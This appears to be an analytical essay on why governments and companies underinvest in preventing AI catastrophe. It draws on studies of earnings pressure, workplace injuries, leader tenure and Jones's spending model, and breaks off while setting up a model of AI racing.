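A confident forecast is the condition that AI safety has most trouble meeting. Actuaries can use the number of forty-year-olds in a country to estimate roughly how many pensioners it will have in 25 years. Nobody can forecast loss of control of AI this way. Even with pensions, a deadline helps. The United States raised payroll taxes and built up a surplus after 1983, but Congress acted when the pension fund was months from running out of money.

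A democracy can lengthen its horizon by giving some decisions to people who don't face elections. Central banks are the usual example. In May 1997, days after winning a large majority, a new British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, so later ministers could not easily make the pre-election cuts that Nordhaus had described. The arrangement works partly because inflation is a published figure that anyone can compare with a target. An AI safety agency would have no such number, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it was doing its job.

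Courts can act for people who have few votes or none. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030 and so threatened the freedom of younger people. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%. But a court needs an existing right or law to apply, and it can't easily make a legislature spend money well.

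Parties can lengthen a government's horizon without taking power away from voters. A leader in a final term may not care about the next election, but younger colleagues need the party's reputation for their own careers and can press the leader to protect it. This would help explain the finding that countries with older parties have fewer earthquake deaths.

Offices created to speak for future generations have a weaker record. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2007 and folded the office into a general ombudsman's, with reduced status, from 2012. The next government can abolish an institution meant to stop governments from sacrificing the future. Central banks last longer, perhaps because investors immediately punish a government that attacks its central bank, while future generations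 can't punish a government that closes their office.

### Does political equality get in the way?

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) question whether justice requires democracy. They start from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse into oppression, because they might belong to a generation that suffers it.

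Porter and Gibbons argue that democracy handles existential risks poorly for three reasons. Voters know little about politics because a single vote hardly matters, they have little incentive to reason carefully, and elections reward quick results. They also argue that, since nobody knows which political system would minimise existential risk, people choosing principles of justice have reason to leave room for experiments. These might include giving better-informed citizens more influence or choosing legislators by lot. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that these alternatives would do better than democracy, or that the case against requiring democracy is decisive. They don't defend autocracy either, since every experiment would have to preserve the other basic liberties, and they don't deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian governments.

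A majority can be right more often than its individual members if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. By a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, if 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 74% of the time, but this falls to about 26% if each has a 49% chance. Porter and Gibbons think most voters are probably more likely to be wrong than right on many important questions, including this one.

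Another answer is to reform democracy with constitutional protection for future people, quotas for young legislators or assemblies chosen by lot. Porter and Gibbons accept that these reforms could make governments look further ahead, but say they might only produce "ignorant and irrational long-termism". They have most hope for the assemblies, whose members would have time to listen to experts. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, are less worried about the conflict, which they think is less clear on closer inspection.

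A better reply uses Porter and Gibbons's own definition of existential catastrophe, which includes oppression from which humanity never recovers. Elections let people end a failed experiment in government without a revolt. If the experiment takes votes away from some citizens, they lose their usual means of ending it, and the people who gained influence get to judge whether it has succeeded. Porter and Gibbons would require any political inequality to benefit everyone, but somebody has to enforce that requirement against those in power. The objection is much weaker against a randomly chosen assembly that advises an elected parliament, because voters could still remove the parliament and abolish the assembly.

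## Does quarterly earnings pressure cut corporate spending on safety?

Listed American companies report their profits every three months, and investors compare them with stock-market analysts' forecasts. eBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects to miss a forecast narrowly can put off repairs or safety training until the next quarter, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

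### Cutting what investors can't see

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) explains why managers cut useful spending to lift profits even when investors know they are doing it. This answers an economist's first objection, which is that investors who know about the cuts will mark the profits down, so managers will gain nothing.

In Stein's model, earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and nobody can tell them apart, so investors treat higher earnings today as a sign of higher earnings later. A manager can raise today's earnings by cutting an investment that outsiders can't see, but this lowers next year's earnings. Investors expect this and subtract the usual boost from reported earnings. If one manager stopped cutting, investors would still subtract it, and that manager's company would look worse than it was. So managers keep cutting, although all of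 them would be better off if nobody did.

The result is a formula for the return that a manager demands before making an unseen investment:

1 + h = [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + (π × α ÷ r)]

- h is the lowest return next year that the manager will accept.
- r is the return that shareholders require.
- π is the fraction of the manager's shares that the manager will sell at today's price.
- α, between 0 and 1, is how much investors raise their forecast of future yearly earnings when today's earnings rise by 1.

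If the manager sells nothing, h equals r and the company makes every worthwhile investment. When shareholders require 10%, α is 0.5 and the manager sells 5% of the shares, 1 + h is (1.10 ÷ 0.95) × 1.25, or about 1.45, so the manager turns down any unseen investment that returns less than 45%. Selling only 5% has a large effect because investors assume that half of each extra dollar of earnings will recur every year, which adds $5 to the company's value.

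Managers can care about today's share price even if they don't plan to sell their own shares. Stein's reasons include the threat of a takeover, the need to issue new shares and pay that depends on the share price.

The model predicts that managers will cut the least visible spending first. Investors can easily see a new factory, but spending on better customer service looks to them like higher costs. So does much safety spending, such as training, supervision and time for checks. The model also predicts less pressure on young companies, because investors learn little from the current earnings of a company whose main product doesn't exist yet.

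The economist Michael Jensen, whom Stein was answering, thought pressure from the stock market was beneficial because it stops managers from wasting money on making their companies bigger. Jensen also pointed out that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investment, so a manager who wants a high share price has no reason to cut investment. Stein replies that if managers accept only projects with very high returns, any project they announce is good news, so share prices can rise on these announcements even when companies invest too little.

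*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that shareholders who sell early can also gain from a good long-term investment. They gain if other investors can recognise the investment as a good one, which is much easier with a modernised factory than with a well-trained night shift.

### What managers do near a forecast

In a survey of 401 financial executives, about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 78% said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*). From the survey and 20 interviews, the study found that executives would rather make operating decisions that might do long-term harm than adjust the accounts within the rules. In a follow-up article, *Value Destruction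 and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) concluded that companies destroy more value by chasing earnings targets than shareholders had lost in the high-profile frauds of the time.

A survey can't show how large the cuts are. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for them in the accounts of about 1,500 US companies between 1990 and 2018. He compared companies that just met analysts' forecasts for the year with companies that just missed. Research and development (R&D) spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met the forecasts, and they had fewer new patents over the next four years. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. This is consistent with accounting rules, under which a company subtracts R&D from profits at once but spreads the cost of a machine over many years.

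Executives have personal reasons to meet earnings forecasts. Those whose companies narrowly met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those whose companies narrowly missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within the next year. On average, about 12% of the chief executives and finance chiefs left each year. At that rate, an executive has about a 27% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 35% for an autocrat facing the average exit risk in Bak and Moon's sample.

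Terry warns that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. Healthy companies can reach their targets with a small cut, so they may be overrepresented among companies that barely meet them.

Terry estimated the effect on the whole economy using a model in which managers want large research budgets for their own prestige and boards use profit targets to restrain them. In the model, the targets raise the value of the average company by about 1%. But because research at one company also benefits others, the targets slow economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lower overall welfare by about 1%.

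Patient owners would help with the problem in Stein's model, where managers cut investments that their own shareholders would want, but not with spillovers like these, which safety spending also has.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested about 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%. Listed companies also increased investment less when new opportunities arose, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. This fits the idea that the stock market makes managers short-sighted, although the study mostly measures investment in fixed assets, which managers in Stein's model should cut last.

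### The sceptics

Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in American corporate tax returns, which cover private companies much more fully. Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in R&D. Companies also shifted investment towards R&D after listing their shares, and cut it after going private. A stock market makes it easier to raise money for risky projects, and here that advantage seems to outweigh any pressure from earnings targets.

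Steven Kaplan (2018) argues that history doesn't support the charge of short-termism, which critics have made against American companies since around 1980. If the critics had been right, decades of neglected investment should have reduced profits by now, but profits have been near record levels. Venture capital funds should also have made unusually high returns from the good projects that listed companies passed up, but their average returns since the late 1990s have been unremarkable.

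Mark Roe, in *Missing the Target* (2022), finds no damage across the economy from quarterly earnings pressure. American companies' R&D spending has risen. Their investment in plant and equipment has weakened, but so has investment in rich countries where stock markets matter less. Investors have also put very high values on technology companies that spend heavily on research and may not earn it back for years.

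These arguments are strong evidence against a large loss of profitable investment. They are weaker evidence against an effect as small as Terry's, since 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be very hard to see in national statistics. They are weaker still on safety, because a company that saves money by exposing other people to danger may have higher profits for decades. The record profits Kaplan cites therefore can't show whether companies do this.

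Roe argues, more convincingly, that companies cause some harms because the damage falls on others, and that people mistakenly blame short-termism for them. If he is right, the remedy is to make companies pay for the damage or forbid them to cause it.

### Injuries at work

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested the effect on safety directly by linking injury records from individual American workplaces to their parent companies' earnings. They used more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They singled out companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because these were the most likely to have strained to reach it.

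The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at these companies and 3.69 at the others, or about one injury for every 24 workers compared with one for every 27. With controls for other differences, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at these companies, which Caskey and Ozel summarize as a gap of roughly 12%.

Injuries seem to have risen partly because people worked faster or longer, since the increase was linked to higher output per employee. Injuries also rose when these companies cut discretionary spending. That is only indirect evidence of cuts to safety, because companies don't publish what they spend on safety and the measure of discretionary spending includes many other costs, such as advertising.

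Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries. This counts against another possible explanation, that a rush of orders could raise both profits and injuries, because a rush big enough to do that would usually push profits well above the forecast.

The gap was smaller where injuries would soon harm the company. Among companies that only just reached their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower in workplaces with a strong union presence and 4.8% lower in states where insurance against injury claims was expensive. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers under pressure apparently pay attention to safety when they will face the consequences of neglecting it themselves.

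Later studies found similar patterns for other harms. UCLA Anderson Review reports that American companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecasts, and that state-owned companies in China emitted more toxic gas when they were under pressure to deliver earnings. So even a government that expects to last for decades can set short-term targets for its factory managers.

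Private equity buyouts allow a before-and-after comparison, because they take a company off the stock market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found a lasting fall in injuries after such buyouts. Its main sample covers 395 workplaces of 114 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% compared with similar workplaces in the same industries, mostly from the second year onwards. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the new owners probably weren't just hiding injuries.

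Several findings suggest that relief from stock market pressure helped reduce injuries. Injuries fell more at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure, such as flattering accounting, many analysts and shareholders who traded often. They also fell more at companies that had been public before their buyouts than at those that had been private. One former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that new owners sometimes planned for two years of lower earnings, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

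A 2018 draft quite firmly linked the fall in injuries after buyouts to relief from market pressure. In the later version, Cohn and colleagues call that link speculative, because their signs of short-term pressure could also reflect other factors, such as company size. Executives said buyouts also brought closer monitoring and simpler work routines, either of which could prevent injuries under any owner.

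Private equity firms usually sell within several years, so they aren't especially patient owners either. Companies where injuries fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is typically the most profitable way for the owners to sell. An owner who plans to sell in a few years may care about injuries, because they happen often and a buyer can check them, but could still ignore a danger expected in twenty years.

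The evidence about analysts is mixed. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, invested more in safety and more often wrote safety clauses into the chief executive's contract. Analysts create the forecasts that managers strain to meet, but they also ask questions about accidents, which makes safety more visible to investors. In Stein's terms, managers have less reason to cut an investment that investors can see.

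### Nuclear plants under market pressure

Accidents at nuclear plants resemble AI catastrophes more than sprains and cuts do, and the evidence from these plants doesn't support the fear that profit-seeking owners neglect safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners depended on market prices, so critics expected them to skimp on safety.

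Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. Fires, serious enforcement actions and malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power became less common at the sold reactors, although such events are rare enough to make the estimates noisy. The sold reactors also produced much more electricity.

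Hausman thinks this happened because a working reactor was extremely profitable. It cost far less to run than competing coal and gas plants, so its owner lost a lot of money every day it was out of service. Safety problems cause long shutdowns. A regulated utility that could recover its costs from customers had less reason to worry about them.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 it was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that market pressure did no detectable harm, although critics had feared it would.

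The sales are better evidence about the profit motive than about quarterly reporting, because many of the utilities that sold reactors also had listed shares. Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running because a shutdown is expensive. An owner whose plant is about to close for good may also skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect.

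Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe from these data. Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with the number of small events, but an owner's incentives to prevent the two are different. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 million. They would refuse to spend $20 million a year to remove the risk, even if they planned to own the company forever.

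### Would fewer reports help?

If earnings pressure does cut useful spending, the obvious remedy is to report earnings less often, but evidence from Britain does not show that this raises investment. From 2007, a European directive required listed companies to publish updates between their half-year reports, and Britain dropped the requirement in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal (2017) found no clear effect on investment or R&D when the updates became compulsory. By the end of 2015, fewer than one company in ten had stopped publishing them. Those that stopped did not invest noticeably more, and they lost some of the analysts who had followed them.

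The historical American evidence is less reassuring. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) studied companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. The companies invested substantially less in fixed assets after they began to report more often. Renhui Fu and colleagues (2020) found that more frequent reporting also led to fewer and less valuable patents.

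The British and American reforms required different amounts of detail. Many British companies gave only a short description of recent business, without full accounts, so an update might contain no profit figure for a manager to inflate. The American rules required figures. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, explains in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that even the half-yearly form contained little more than sales, profits and tax, with no detailed balance sheet or cash flows. Investors could see profits between annual reports but not what a company had given up to earn them. Stein's managers cut most under these conditions. Today's quarterly reports contain far more, so the results from the 1950s and 1960s may overstate the effect of a change now.

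Fewer reports may also not remove the pressure. The companies in Terry's study cut R&D around full-year forecasts, which would exist however often companies reported. Half-year earnings are also less noisy than quarterly earnings, so investors would probably give each report more weight.

The United States may soon provide better evidence. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to the annual report. Companies could also keep reporting quarterly, which has been compulsory since 1970. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026), the proposal followed President Trump's call to end compulsory quarterly reports. Supporters such as the stock exchange operator Nasdaq say the change would save money and let managers concentrate on longer-term results. Critics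 worry that companies will hide bad news for longer. Companies that switch could still hold quarterly earnings calls and publish forecasts, which would preserve much of the pressure.

Most people who wrote to the SEC opposed making quarterly reports optional. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that by 9 July, three days after the deadline for comments, an accounting professor's tracker had classified 11,997 individual letters, about 97% of them against. In a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers, only 32% expected companies to keep filing quarterly reports if they had a choice. The British experience suggests that more companies would keep filing them than the respondents expected. In August the campaign group Keep It Quarterly said in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the SEC was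 pressing ahead anyway. The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December 2026.

### Founders with extra votes

Dual-class shares reduce the pressure more directly than a new reporting timetable would. A founder with most of the votes can't lose the company to a hostile bidder and needn't fear dismissal after a bad quarter. In Stein's model, this lowers the weight the manager puts on today's share price. If that weight fell from 5% to zero in the example above, the return the manager demanded from unseen investments would drop from 45% to 10%. Jensen would reply that the same protection also makes it easier for the founder to waste other shareholders' money.

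Bradford Jordan, Soojung Kim and Mark Liu (2016) found that companies with two classes of shares faced less short-term market pressure than similar companies with one, and had faster sales growth and more intensive R&D. When companies gave up their dual-class structure, the pressure increased, and sales growth and R&D intensity weakened. But the companies chose when to make this change, and may have made it because their best opportunities had already passed.

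Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that when insiders' votes exceeded their economic stake by a wider margin, chief executives were paid more, acquisitions hurt shareholders more, and each dollar of investment added less to the company's value. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake and less when they had more votes.

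The balance seems to change as a company ages. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors valued dual-class companies more highly than comparable companies when they went public, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. One explanation is that a founder's vision is most useful early on, while the protection from dismissal lasts indefinitely. Papaioannou and van Zanden found a similar decline among long-serving rulers in Africa and the Near East. Some companies now let the extra votes expire after a fixed number of years, which limits entrenchment but also sets an end date for the founder's control, as a term limit does for a president.

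These studies measure company value, pay and investment, not accidents, so they can't show whether founders with extra votes run safer companies. They do suggest that the founder's own preferences matter more at these companies. A founder who owns 5% of the shares and controls the votes gives up only $5 million of personal wealth when the company spends an extra $100 million on safety. Spending that $100 million on being first to release a product would cost the founder the same amount.

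## Who gives a later AI catastrophe the most weight?

A founder who controls a company may look further ahead than an autocrat, but usually has a much smaller stake in what happens to the country. To compare actors who differ in both respects, we can calculate how much of a future loss each of them takes into account today:

weight = (share of the loss) × (chance of still being exposed to it in year T) × (discount factor)^T

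If a leader cares about a loss only while in office, the middle term is (1 − exit hazard)^T. A weight of 0.15 means that a loss of 100 to the country counts as 15 in the leader's decision, so that leader will pay for a precaution only if it prevents nearly $7 of damage (1/0.15) for each dollar spent. The discount factor is 0.99 for everyone, so actors differ only in their stakes and exposure.

### How long leaders last

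The usual source for exit hazards is Archigos, a dataset of the people who actually held power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) reports a median tenure of 729 days, or about two years. The mean is just over four years because a few leaders stayed for decades, but only one in twenty lasted more than 16 years.

Abandoned Footnotes' *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012) estimates that half of absolute monarchs leave office within about 12 years, and half of leaders in countries with competitive elections leave within about 2 years. If a leader's chance of leaving were the same every year, it would be about 5.6% a year for the monarchs and 29% for the elected leaders.

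Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, used Archigos data up to 2016 to estimate the risk that people inside the country remove a leader, by a vote, a coup or any other means. This risk stays nearly level from year to year in the most democratic countries but falls in the most autocratic ones, where their estimates imply that it is about a third as high in a ruler's tenth year as in the first.

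This explains why autocrats can seem durable even though their average tenure is only 5.2 years, compared with 3.1 years for democratic leaders. Many autocrats fall quickly, but the famous ones are mostly those who lasted. Fitting the estimated curve to autocrats' median tenure of 2.4 years gives a new autocrat about a 23% chance of lasting ten years. One who has already lasted ten years has about a 54% chance of lasting ten more, equivalent to a roughly 6% chance of leaving office each year.

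Papaioannou and van Zanden found no such decline among rulers in Africa and the Near East, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate the risk of dying in office separately and find that it rises with time. Illness also makes a ruler easier to overthrow, since supporters have little reason to stay loyal to someone who won't live to reward them. In the year a leader dies of a chronic illness, their risk of removal is nearly four times that of a healthy leader.

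Treisman (2014) found in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* that leaders change more often in military and personalist dictatorships than in monarchies and one-party states. Kings and party leaders are therefore likely to have more time in power ahead of them than generals.

Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* counts 411 changes of chief executive at more than 3,600 firms, a rate of 11% a year. A constant hazard of 11% implies an average tenure of about nine years. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* reports an average of 9.0 years for chief executives who left large listed companies around the world in the first half of 2026. The average was 6.6 years in the first half of 2025, so a single figure doesn't prove much. Still, 11% is close to the rate in Terry's study and much lower than the hazard for most elected leaders.

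The 3% hazard for a founder with most of the votes is a guess that allows for death, illness, loss of interest and a sale of the company.

### When the harm might come

Forecasters usually try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, not when a catastrophe will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A less general system could cause a catastrophe before AGI arrives, or a catastrophe could come long after AGI or never.

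According to their review, prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected it sooner, within one to four years of early 2026. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted a year before. But the respondents answered in 2023, before the rapid progress that followed.

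The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the question. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues report that a change in wording can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

It makes sense, then, to calculate weights for several dates. Three years from now is within the range the company leaders gave, ten years is in the middle of the markets' decade, and thirty years is somewhat later than the survey's median.

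### Harm that costs money and power

The actors in the next table are invented for illustration. The autocrat takes a third of national income and has a 7% exit hazard, slightly above the monarchs' rate. The elected leader has a 25% hazard and acts for a majority that receives four fifths of national income. Those voters together have the same stake, but they remain exposed until they die, and 1% of them die each year. The company bears a tenth of the loss, as a company worth $10 billion would if it caused $100 billion of damage and went bankrupt.

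| Actor | Share of loss | Yearly hazard | Weight on harm in 3 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 1/3 | 7% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Elected leader | 4/5 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Voters in the majority | 4/5 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Salaried chief executive | 1/10 | 11% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Controlling founder | 1/10 | 3% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

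The elected leader gives more weight than the autocrat to harm in three years, and much less to harm in ten. To find the date at which they are equal, we set the ratio of their chances of still being in office against the ratio of their stakes:

(0.93 ÷ 0.75)^T = (4/5) ÷ (1/3) = 2.4

This gives T = 4.1 years. The discount factor cancels because it is the same for both. The autocrat therefore gives more weight only to harms over about four years away.

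Changing the autocrat's hazard makes little difference. The date moves to 3.5 years if the hazard is 4% and to 4.8 years if it is 10%. The elected leader's hazard matters much more. A prime minister who has no term limit, faces an election every four years and has a 60% chance of winning each one has a hazard of about 12% a year, which moves the date to around 16 years.

Voters give a catastrophe more weight than the autocrat does, whatever its date, because they have a larger stake and a lower hazard. This applies to a majority acting together, since a single voter has a tiny stake and almost no influence. An elected government may still give the catastrophe less weight than its voters do, given Healy and Malhotra's evidence that preparing for disasters wins few votes.

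Founders have long horizons but small stakes. The founder in the table gives harm in ten years less than half the weight that the autocrat does, and gives more weight than the autocrat only to harm more than about 29 years away. The chief executive gives less weight than the elected leader to any harm within about 12 years, despite being much more likely to still be in the job.

The elected leader's weight of 0.0001 on harm in thirty years is hard to believe. It comes from assuming that leaders stop caring about their country the day they leave office, which is least plausible for democratic leaders. Goemans and colleagues found that about three quarters of all leaders go unpunished in the year after they leave power. Most former presidents and prime ministers still live in the country and have savings, children and a reputation there. Among leaders whose domestic opponents remove them by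 force or other irregular means, only about 20% escape exile, prison or death. An autocrat who expects to leave that way has less reason to care what happens to the country afterwards.

A little concern for the country after leaving office is enough to change the result. If retired elected leaders give the country's losses about 15% of the weight they gave them in office, and fallen autocrats give them none, the two give equal weight to harm ten years from now. For harm thirty years from now, 5% is enough to make them equal. Having an heir would shift the balance back towards the autocrat.

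Nobody knows when the harm would come, and this uncertainty also narrows the gap between the two leaders. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it comes in three years, a 40% chance that it comes in ten and a 20% chance that it comes in thirty. The average weights are then 0.17 for the autocrat, 0.15 for the elected leader and 0.65 for the voters. The autocrat's greater patience adds little because most of the weight comes from the earliest date. If the harm is certain to come in three years, the autocrat's long horizon is no advantage, and the leader with the larger stake gives the harm more weight.

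### Harm that kills

A leader's chance of still being exposed to extinction at a later date is the chance of still being alive then, so the formula depends on the leader's age but not on tenure.

Xi Jinping is 73 and Vladimir Putin is 74. Donald Trump, an elected president, is 80. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, is 41, and Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through dual-class shares, is 42. The table uses US death rates for men from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. The last three columns show the chance of being alive at each date multiplied by the years of life a man of that age could still expect.

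| Age now | Alive in 3 years | In 10 years | In 30 years | Expected years lost if the harm comes in 3 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 97% | 87% | 45 | 38 | 19 |
| 41 | 99% | 96% | 74% | 35 | 28 | 10 |
| 73 | 91% | 63% | 0.3% | 10 | 4 | under 0.1 |
| 80 | 83% | 38% | under 0.1% | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |

A man of 73 who can never lose office has almost no selfish reason to worry about extinction in thirty years, while a man of 41 has a strong one even if he expects to lose his job next year. If extinction were three years away, their chances of being alive for it would be nearly the same, at 91% and 99%, but the younger man would lose three and a half times as many years of life.

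These figures are only a rough guide to how long a particular leader will survive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite evidence that political elites tend to live as long as the best medicine of their time allows. But in the same study, 15% of leaders in the most autocratic group died by assassination, execution or other killing, compared with 2% in the most democratic group, so an autocrat may reasonably fear a coup more than an AI system.

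An elderly ruler might also want faster AI progress because it could bring medical treatments that extend life.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that economic growth was about one percentage point higher than otherwise in the year before a chronically ill leader died, which goes against the idea that rulers with little time left neglect the economy. They think a dying leader has to offer supporters more now because promises about the future are no longer credible. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, by contrast, find that growth falls as dictators age. The two results may be compatible if ageing is gradual and illness forces a ruler to act at once. In any case, a ruler who spends more to keep supporters happy this year is not preparing for a later harm.

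### Does discounting explain low spending?

Jones's model can be used to test how much patience should matter. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately:

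(value of the lives that spending could save, in years of GDP) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × number of years)

For the first term, Jones uses the usual value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with forty years left. After ten years, thirty are left, worth $7.5 million, or about 120 times a year's consumption after discounting. Multiplying 120 by the 1% risk, and by the half of that risk that money can remove, gives 0.6. The second term is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.2. Subtracting it from the first gives 0.4, or 40% of GDP. The approximation doesn't hold for a share that large, and the exact answer is 15.8%. If the risk is only 0.5%, the approximation gives 10% and the exact answer is 8.3%.

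Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk is 2% instead of 1% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

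When Jones drew the uncertain assumptions at random, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of cases, and the optimal amount averaged 8.1%. These simulations capped the existential risk at 2%. With a 10% cap, spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 86.5% of cases. The higher cap isn't extreme, since the median AI researcher in a survey Jones cites put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Quality Digest quotes his conclusion that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

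Impatience is a poor explanation for the gap. If we change only the discount factor in Jones's baseline model, from 0.99 to 0.95 for the ten years before the danger, the best amount of safety spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to about 11%. With a factor of 0.90, a loss in ten years counts for only about a third as much as one today, but the best amount is still about 5%. It reaches zero only when the factor drops below about 0.86.

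Doubts about how well the precautions work have a much stronger effect. Spending 5.9% of GDP is worthwhile if money can remove a fifth of the risk, but no spending is worthwhile if money can remove only a tenth. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 0.1%.

Jones's model is weakest on what precautions can achieve. Nobody has measured how much AI risk a billion dollars of research removes, so Jones tries almost every possible value, from no effect to nearly complete success. The share of simulations in which spending is worthwhile depends on treating all those values as equally likely. Someone with good reason to think safety research achieves very little would get a different answer from the same model.

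A small stake also discourages spending more than impatience does. In the baseline, an actor that pays the full cost of a precaution but bears only a tenth of the loss, like the company in the first table, would spend nothing even if it didn't discount the future at all.

Old age can have the same effect. If every year of life has the same value, a 73-year-old facing extinction in ten years has about a seventh as much to lose as Jones's 40-year-old. A selfish taxpayer of that age would spend nothing in the baseline, but would spend something if the risk were 5%. This reasoning applies less well to a 73-year-old ruler, who pays for most precautions with other people's money.

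Short tenure could explain low spending on a disaster that leaves most people alive, because a former leader may escape much of the damage. Suppose such a disaster would do the country as much harm as extinction does in Jones's baseline, and each actor treats the whole cost of prevention as their own. With the first table's weights for harm in ten years, voters would spend about 12% of GDP a year and the elected leader would spend nothing. The autocrat would also spend nothing, because the one-third stake cancels out the longer horizon.

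## When does patience lead to racing instead of safety?

A ruler who expects thirty more years in power wants to survive them and to be ahead of his rivals. The further ahead he looks, the more both goals matter to him. If advanced AI is dangerous, wanting to survive is a reason to slow down. But he also has a reason to hurry if the winner of an AI race would keep its lead.

### When the prize and the danger arrive

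Suppose an actor earns 10 a year and can keep earning it for ever by developing AI slowly. Racing would raise the income to 15 a year for good, but it carries a single risk, p, of a disaster that leaves the actor with nothing. In one version the disaster strikes immediately, if at all, and the extra income starts after ten years. In the other, the extra income starts immediately and the disaster can strike only after ten years. With a discount factor of d, racing is the better choice when:

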